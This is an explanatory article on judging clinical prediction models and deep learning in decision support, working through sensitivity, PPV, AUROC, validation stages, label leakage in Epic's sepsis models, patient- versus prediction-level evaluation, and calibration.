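# Reliability, interpretability and feasibility of deep learning in clinical decision support

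## Clinical prediction models and the stages of testing them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient when they are making a decision, such as a warning that two drugs interact, an outline around a suspicious spot on a mammogram, or an estimate of the chance that someone on the ward will deteriorate overnight. Many of these systems contain a clinical prediction model, which is a formula or trained program that turns a patient's data into an estimated probability or score for a diagnosis or future event. Doctors have used simple models for decades, some of them calculated by adding up points on paper. Newer models increasingly use deep learning, a family of methods in which a program with a very large number of adjustable weights works directly from raw data such as the pixels of a scan. Whether a hospital should rely on such a program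 depends on its reliability (how often its output is right, and for whom), its interpretability (whether people can follow how it reached that output) and its feasibility (whether the hospital has the data, staff and money to run it).

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) cite more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Clinicians routinely use very few of them. Many are based on data from too few patients, are incompletely reported, or have no clear link to a decision made in practice. In *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2026) asked for fewer new models and more testing of existing ones.

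### From record to action

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto chose to predict vomiting from chemotherapy, which is among the side effects that patients dread most. Guidelines say which drugs prevent it, but many children do not get the recommended care. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital runs its models. The invented case of a nine-year-old who comes in for chemotherapy can illustrate roughly how that process works.

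Nurses, laboratories and the pharmacy enter data into the child's electronic health record, and a daily process copies the data into a separate database. A program then extracts the variables the model needs. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at eight and enters it at ten, a model that runs at nine cannot use it, so Yan and colleagues advise developers to use the time each value was entered. Some of the hospital's models run every morning before the ward round, and others run at a fixed interval before a scheduled operation. An output of 0.34 for the child would mean an estimated 34% chance of vomiting.

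The system notifies a member of staff only when the score is above an alert threshold, which has to be chosen beforehand. At the Toronto hospital, the clinical team chooses it from a table of what each threshold would have produced. In one hypothetical example with 930 cases over ten months, a threshold of 0.192 gives about 49 alerts a month and catches 75% of the events, while a threshold of 0.586 gives about 7 alerts a month and catches 19%. A team that cannot respond to 49 alerts a month may be better off with fewer.

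The child's score of 0.34 is above the lower threshold, so the system sends an alert. For predictions that need no immediate response, the hospital prefers to email one coordinating person rather than show a pop-up in the record. In the vomiting project, pharmacists receive the alerts about high-risk inpatients. The pharmacist compares the child's anti-nausea drugs with the guideline and asks the oncologist to change them if they do not meet it. A written care pathway sets out these steps in advance. Even an accurate prediction does not help the child if the pharmacist is busy and leaves the email unread.

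Models that analyze images work in much the same way. For example, a model takes a CT scan and produces a score for a suspected clot in the lung. If the score is high enough, the scan moves to the top of the radiologist's list.

### Regressions, tree ensembles and deep networks

The oldest common type of model is the logistic regression. It multiplies each of the patient's values (age, blood pressure and so on) by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. It then converts the total into a probability:

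total = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a predicted risk of 50%, and a total of −2 gives about 12%. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, use a model of this kind to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. It has eight predictors and fits on a page, so a doctor with a calculator could check any single prediction.

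A tree ensemble combines hundreds of decision trees, because a single tree gives only a crude estimate. Each tree reaches its estimate through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 70 or has a heart rate above 110. A random forest builds each tree from a different random sample of the patients and averages the trees' estimates. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Ensembles easily pick up combinations, such as a low blood pressure that matters mainly when the patient also has a fever, whereas in a regression somebody has to think of that combination and add it. A person can read any one of the trees, but can hardly follow several hundred at once.

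A deep network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, much as a logistic regression does, applies a simple curve to it, and passes the result to the layer above. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the final output matches the known answers as closely as possible. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that the network extracts features from raw images or free text without needing variables designed by people. A radiologist must measure a tumour and type in its diameter before a regression can use it, whereas a network can take the scan itself. However, a single weight among millions has no meaning that a doctor could check.

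This difference largely explains where hospitals use each type of model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. One is a logistic regression that uses demographic, clinical and laboratory measurements to estimate the risk that a patient will need a permanent stoma after surgery for an obstructing colon cancer. The other is a deep network that estimates whether a patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can come and go, from an electrocardiogram (ECG) recorded while the heart is beating normally. Deep networks have their clearest advantage on images and ECGs. Regressions and tree ensembles remain common for record data, where each column already has a meaning, and a failure of one of those models is not evidence about deep learning.

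Most AI medical devices on the market are also for imaging. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted every device using AI or machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 1,059 were for radiology and 126 were for cardiovascular medicine.

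Large language models are deep networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In hospitals they mostly handle documents. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the record system of a European university hospital. In five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mainly to find information and get help with documentation. Clinicians also consult such models about treatment. In October 2026, Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reported that monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. These systems usually produce prose rather than a probability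 that can be compared with a threshold, so the measures below do not apply to them directly.

### Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC

Suppose a model estimates the risk of some event for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom later have it, and the hospital flags everyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

| | Had the event | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
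| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the system does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The PPV mostly reflects what clinicians experience when they receive alerts. In this example, more than half of the alerts are false even though sensitivity and specificity both look good.

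PPV also depends heavily on how common the event is. If the sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 patients in 1,000 have the event, the system flags 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the other 990, and the PPV drops to 7%. Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is misleading here because the system in the table scores 89%, while a program that never flagged anybody would score 90%.

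All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold, whereas the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every possible threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, suppose two patients with the event score 0.7 and 0.3, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient with the event and a patient without it. The patient with the event has the higher score in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

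The AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. It does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although a woman almost certain to have ovarian cancer would then appear to be at very low risk. They also reject the idea that a particular AUROC value makes a model useful, because the measure does not account for the harm done by false positives and false negatives. A model's AUROC also needs to be compared with that of existing tools. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that an AUROC of 0.85 is less impressive when a free existing score reaches 0.83.

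### The stages of testing

A model almost always looks good on the patients its developers used to build it. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with a regression model that predicted death within 28 days of a traumatic injury from four real predictors and ten noise variables. The model had an AUROC of 0.815 when they fitted it to all 20,207 patients in the dataset. They then refitted it on smaller samples and tested each version on the same patients used to fit it. With small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. This happened because of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the sample along with the real pattern.

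**Internal validation** corrects for this by testing whether the pattern holds for other patients from the same population. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into, for example, ten groups, build the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat the process until every group has been used for testing. Bootstrapping serves a similar purpose, using repeated random resamples of the data. Many studies instead split the patients once, at random, into one set for building the model and another for testing it. Collins and colleagues advise against this because it wastes data when the dataset is small and makes it easy for developers to repeat the split until the model performs well.

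Good results so far could still depend on one hospital's patients, practices and machines. **External validation** tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place or time. Riley and colleagues built a heart attack model on 2,188 patients from one American region of a large trial, then applied it to the trial's other 38,642 patients. The AUROC was a respectable 0.81, but the model overestimated the risk of death when it predicted a risk above about 20%. This was a fairly easy test because all the patients came from one trial. Results can be much worse in harder tests. A sepsis model in use at hundreds of US hospitals reached an AUROC of only 0.63 at a large academic centre, according to Abdelqader and colleagues. Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated" because performance varies between places and periods, so success at one hospital does not guarantee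 success at another.

Both of these stages normally use stored data, which can be more complete than the record at the moment of prediction. In a **silent trial**, the hospital runs the model on live data, in the system where it is meant to work, without showing the output to those giving care. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists what a hospital can learn this way, including whether the model performs locally, whether running it is practical and where to set the threshold. Because nobody acts on the output, a silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would decide differently, as *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for reading tissue samples, explains.

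Testing whether a model improves care or health requires showing clinicians its predictions. A **trial of effects** does this by comparing patients whose clinicians have the model with patients whose clinicians do not, ideally assigned at random. Some plans add steps before or after the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, puts a smaller study of how clinicians use the tool before the randomised trial, and continued surveillance after it.

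Few products reach this stage. Of the 1,357 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined, they could link 34 to registered trials, and 3 to trials whose main outcome was a measure such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because they found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, which would miss trials that hospitals or universities ran later. But even if the true numbers were several times higher, the great majority of devices would still lack this kind of evidence.

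### Three questions about trust

People often ask whether doctors can trust a model, and the word runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the prediction is right. Validation and silent trials address this, provided that the model predicts what people care about. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help managing their care. Its developers trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for future need. It predicted costs as intended, but Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm systematically missed Black patients with high needs.

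Another question is whether the clinician can tell when a prediction is wrong. A PPV of 47% means that 80 of the 170 flagged patients were flagged correctly and 90 were not, but the pharmacist cannot tell from it which group a particular child belongs to. The clinician's judgement therefore matters as much as the model's performance, and people are not reliably good at recognising wrong predictions. In mammogram experiments cited by Abdelqader and colleagues, incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced. Developers often offer explanations of individual predictions as a remedy, but whether these help also needs testing.

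The last question is whether using the model helps, which good answers to the other two do not guarantee. The model may identify patients whom staff were already worried about, or make a correct prediction too late for anyone to act on it. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to a large language model did no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model by itself outperformed both groups. However, doctors who had help with difficult cases from AMIE, a different system that Google built for medical conversations, did outperform those using ordinary search tools. Conversely, a model with a mediocre AUROC might still be worth having if staff can dismiss its false alarms in seconds and it catches events they would have missed.

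## What accuracy figures show: the Epic sepsis models

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model reached an AUROC of only 0.63 at a large academic centre. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*), and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. The model runs inside the electronic health record that Epic Systems sells, which many US hospitals use. Outside researchers have tested the model unusually often, with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.94. Part of that range is due to a better version that Epic released in 2022, but a surprising amount comes from the evaluators' choices.

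Version 1, from 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model that a hospital can tune on its own past patients before switching it on. Both produce a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, usually every 15 minutes. Neither is a deep network, but an AUROC depends only on the scores and the outcomes, so the same choices would change the figure for a deep network too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

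### Version 1 outside Epic's own tests

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, based on three sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital and got 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommends, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%.

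An Epic spokesperson, quoted by TechTarget, replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The spokesperson also said that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do first and had used a threshold that flagged many patients. The 183 patients did have sepsis and did not receive timely antibiotics. However, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 of them for each such patient. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. The lack of tuning might partly explain it.

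The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not what matters to patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that another hospital got 0.83, the top of Epic's range, when it tested version 1 against diagnosis codes. That hospital also had different patients, so the codes may not fully explain the result.

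A later study of version 1 covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest figures, 0.54 and 0.56, came from hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, while the two highest, both 0.72, came from hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests this may be because sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

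*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The pooled AUROC for version 1 of the sepsis model was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below Epic's range. An estimated 99.7% of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance, so 0.65 is a poor guide to what any particular hospital would get. The pooled data cover 922,754 encounters, but the eleven results are not fully independent, because nine come from the nine-hospital study and the other two come from the same Michigan centre in overlapping periods.

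Another Epic tool, the deterioration index, predicts transfer to intensive care or death. It did almost as well in outside tests as in Epic's own, averaging 0.79 against 0.80. Epic's end-of-life index did worse in outside tests, averaging 0.76 against 0.89.

### How a clinician's suspicion gets into the score

Suppose a nurse notices at 2:00 p.m. that a patient is confused. The doctor suspects an infection, orders a blood culture and a lactate test, and starts antibiotics at 2:30. Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as an input, so the patient's score rises at 2:45 and triggers an alert. At 5:00, a laboratory result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who compares the alert with the criteria counts it as a correct prediction made more than two hours in advance, but the alert gave the doctor no new information.

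This is called label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs. Tests can leak the answer just as treatments can, since a doctor who orders a blood culture usually already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) points out that such data can make a model very accurate but enter the record too late to help anyone start treatment sooner.

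To find out how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues calculated the performance of version 1 three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Each time they used the patient's highest score up to a different cutoff point. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
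|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had set in, so it is a poor measure of early warning. The last row is closest to what a hospital wants from an alert, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Blood culture orders made the most difference. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores before the first culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they counted only those before the first order for fluids.

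Leakage probably accounts for only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier in a stay, the record also contains less information, and the patient may not look ill yet. For comparison, the researchers built a simple regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51. Having to predict earlier may therefore explain more than half of the drop for version 1, and leakage is a plausible reason for the rest.

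The method may also have slightly understated the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it counted only scores from the hours before treatment. For patients who never had any of these orders, it counted scores from the entire stay, which gave them more chances of a high one. This could explain why the AUROC was below 0.5. Epic responded, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the model within other clinical workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Whether patients benefit is a separate question from whether the model recognises sepsis before clinicians do.

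The time allowed between an alert and the onset of sepsis matters just as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits in Houston, 7,183 of which had an alert from version 1 of the model. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of these, a PPV of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay raises the number to 2,253 and the PPV to 31.4%, with the same model, patients and threshold. But in half of these cases the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

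### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic designed version 2 to address several of these criticisms. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own patients. They used its live scores from just after each system switched it on. Version 1 was still running in the background, so they could compare the two directly. Version 2 had a higher AUROC in all four systems, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

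| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first sepsis order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
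| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Leakage seems to be a much smaller problem than in version 1. When the researchers moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03. For the cases the model detected, the median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

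Even so, most alerts are false. Out of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 involve sepsis, and with 60% sensitivity the model flags about 25 of them. Its specificity is 83%, so it also wrongly flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. That makes 25 correct flags out of 188, which is the 13% PPV in the table. Sepsis is less than half as common at MetroHealth, which by itself would lower the PPV, but specificity there is 96%, so there are only about 39 false flags per 1,000 encounters and the PPV is 20%.

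The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranges from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would get many more false alerts with Michigan's. A hospital therefore cannot take a threshold from another hospital's published results, even for the same product. The score is also not a percentage risk, so a hospital has no obvious threshold to start from.

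The AUROCs also leave out some patients whom the model could not help. In the first hour of a visit, version 2 gives unreliable scores unless a blood count is available, so Epic recommends ignoring them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model's sensitivity was 60% among the remaining 70%, so it gave advance warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the scores that clinicians would see, but a manager who wants to know how much sepsis the system will catch needs the 42% figure.

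The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the last row of the table counts every score above the threshold. There were 21 to 35 such scores for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. If sepsis at any later point in the stay is included, the number drops to between 4 and 8. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the volume, which matters for staffing, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

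Because the alerts were live, they may also have influenced the measured outcome. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis. They found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, and clinicians at all four sites had already been receiving alerts from version 1, so the effect was probably small, though only a silent trial would have removed it.

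### What counts as a case of sepsis

No laboratory test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so evaluators decide by applying a set of rules to the patient's record. Dutta and colleagues compared three such sets of rules using a silent trial of version 2 of the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England. Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, requires signs of a suspected infection, such as a culture and antibiotics, together with worsening organ function. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, is based on signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, together with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, designed for public health surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

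The scores and the 198,494 encounters were the same for all three sepsis definitions, but the AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. Although SEP-1 had a higher AUROC than Sepsis-3, its PPV was lower, at about 7% compared with 11%, when each definition's best-balanced threshold was used. One reason is that only 1.2% of encounters met SEP-1, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3. The model had also been trained to predict Sepsis-3, which may have raised its PPV for that definition.

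The choice of patients changed the result even more than the choice of label. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Many of these patients are clearly low risk, so the model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. Among patients who were admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts on its wards.

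Dutta and colleagues also checked for leakage. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, which fits poorly with their conclusion that performance before clinical recognition was not significantly worse. But a measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that this check left a sicker group of patients, who are harder to rank, so leakage may not be the reason for the fall.

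All of this assumes that a warning is early enough if it comes before the patient meets the definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. By that standard, the median warning that version 2 gave before sepsis onset was too short at Emory (1.9 hours) and MetroHealth (4.2 hours). The survey covered only eight written cases, and clinicians may be more decisive when reading a summary than on a busy ward. But if its results are even roughly right, a model can give a warning before the patient meets the definition and still miss the time when clinicians would start treatment.

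### One score per patient or every score

A patient who stays for three days gets nearly 300 scores. Most evaluators keep only the highest and calculate an AUROC with one score per patient or hospital stay, which is called a patient-level evaluation. In a prediction-level evaluation, evaluators use scores from throughout the stay and check whether sepsis followed each one within a set time.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at both the patient level and the prediction level, using the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They ran version 2 of the model silently and untuned. At the patient level, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This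 gave an AUROC of 0.86. At the prediction level, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaging the results across the hours, with more weight for hours with more patients, gave an AUROC of 0.62.

An invented example with three patients illustrates the difference. Ann develops sepsis 30 hours after admission. Her score is usually 10, but it briefly reaches 35 at hour 21 and 40 at hour 28. Ben comes in with a sprained wrist, never scores above 12 and goes home after five hours. Carl stays for three days and doesn't develop sepsis. His score is 15 except for a brief rise to 30 on the first evening.

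At the patient level, Ann scores 40, Ben 12 and Carl 30. Ann scores highest, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. At the prediction level, Ben has gone home by hour 24, Ann's recent score is 10 and Carl's is 15. The model wrongly ranks Ann below Carl, so the AUROC for that hour is 0. At hour 28, Ann has 40 and Carl still has 15, so the AUROC is 1. The average for these two hours is 0.5.

The patient-level figure is higher partly because the evaluator knew when Ann's sepsis would begin and picked her most favourable score. Nobody on the ward knows that, and at hour 24 they would have seen a reassuring 10. The patient-level calculation also leaves out her 35 at hour 21, which is a false alert at the prediction level because it came nine hours before sepsis, outside the window. Ben, who was easy to rank, counts for as much as Carl at the patient level, although he had left long before anyone needed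 to tell Ann and Carl apart. This last effect may be large in practice, because a short stay offers few opportunities for a high score. In the Boston hospitals, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it. Taking the highest score works against the model for patients like Carl, who stay a long time without sepsis, but they were a minority.

False alerts also increased. Tuttle and colleagues found that an alert threshold of 25 produced about 6 false alerts for every true one at the patient level and 24 at the prediction level.

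They also simulated muting, in which the system stays silent for eight hours after each alert, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. In the example, Ann's alert at hour 21 would silence the system until hour 29 and hide the score of 40. Early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so this could happen often. However, the drop to 0.53 may overstate the harm to care, since a nurse who responded to the first alert might well keep monitoring Ann.

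Wong and colleagues also evaluated performance at the prediction level, and their AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours are much better than 0.62. One likely reason is that all four of their health systems had tuned the model. Window length probably matters less, because Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with a tuned model and the same eight-hour window that Tuttle and colleagues used.

The averaging method may matter more. Tuttle and colleagues started their evaluation two hours after admission and compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Pooling scores from all hours instead gives the model credit for scoring patients higher soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. The definitions of organ dysfunction also differed slightly. None of these studies ran the tuned and untuned models on the same patients, so it is unknown how much of the gap tuning would close.

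Which evaluation is more useful depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If a high score puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the patient-level figure is reasonably close to what staff will experience. If each high score interrupts a nurse, the prediction-level figure is closer.

Similar problems affect research on sepsis models generally. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction models* covered 91 studies. The median AUROC was 0.886 when researchers tested models six hours before sepsis began, a time they could identify only afterwards, and 0.783 when they tested models on outside patients over the full stay. The review also used a utility score, which rewards timely warnings and penalises late or false ones. The median score was 0.381 in internal validation and −0.164 in external validation, where the penalties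 typically outweighed the rewards.

### Results by age

The patient-level AUROC of 0.86 in the Boston hospitals averages over very different groups of patients. Tuttle and colleagues broke it down by age, using an alert threshold of 25 for all patients.

| Age | Had sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
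| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

More than half of the sepsis cases were in patients over 69, the group in which the model was worst at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. The overall figure is better partly because it includes easy comparisons across age groups, such as between an 80-year-old with sepsis and a 25-year-old without it. Patients over 69 accounted for about a quarter of the hospitalisations but, based on these specificities, about 60% of the false alerts. In patients under 34, the model rarely raised a false alert but missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

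A lower threshold for young patients would catch more of their cases. A higher one for old patients would reduce false alerts but miss more cases in the group with the most sepsis. Changing the threshold would not raise the AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC was 0.86 for both men and women, and between 0.84 and 0.90 across racial groups. In the four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that performance was closely related to how common sepsis was in each group, and found no clear sign that age, sex or race made a further difference.

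## Calibration: whether stated risks match observed rates

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates of an event. Many models, unlike Epic's sepsis score, produce a probability, and doctors and patients take it at face value. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance of a live birth for couples considering in vitro fertilisation, but only 20 in 100 of these couples go on to have a baby. The estimate gives them false hope, however well the model ranks couples.

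Poor calibration can also lead to overtreatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon et al., 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2 (AUROC 0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated their risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. With the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

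The AUROC cannot detect miscalibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Even so, researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The first, **mean calibration**, requires only that the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. A model can meet this standard while predicting 15% for patients whose real risk is 5% and 5% for an equal number whose real risk is 15%.

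**Weak calibration** also requires the right amount of spread, so that on average the predictions are neither too close to 0% and 100% nor too close to the overall rate. **Moderate calibration**, which is closest to what most people mean by calibration, requires the observed rate to match the predicted risk at every predicted value. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event. **Strong calibration** requires this match for every combination of predictor values. If 70-year-old smokers with diabetes and 40-year-old non-smokers both have a predicted risk of 10%, then 10 in 100 must have the event in each group.

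A hospital can check mean and weak calibration in a fairly small dataset, because each is summarized by one or two numbers. Checking moderate calibration means estimating a whole curve, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. They call strong calibration utopian. It requires accurate risks for every combination of predictor values, and twenty yes-or-no predictors have more than a million combinations, most of which no hospital will see. A network that reads scans receives a new combination of pixel values for practically every patient.

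A calibrated model can also be useless if it doesn't separate patients who will have the event from those who won't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the event and a model gives every patient a risk of 10%. The predicted risk matches the observed rate, so the model has moderate calibration. But its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold flags either everybody or nobody.

### Measuring calibration

In their 2024 guidance on performance measures, Van Calster and colleagues apply each measure to ADNEX, a regression model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it with data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data come from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

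The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. The predicted risks for the 894 women add up to about 353 malignant tumours, but 434 were observed. The ratio is therefore 434/353, or 1.23, which means there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

The calibration intercept and slope come from a regression of the outcome on the model's own predictions:

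logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A well-calibrated model has an intercept (a) of 0 and a slope (b) of 1.

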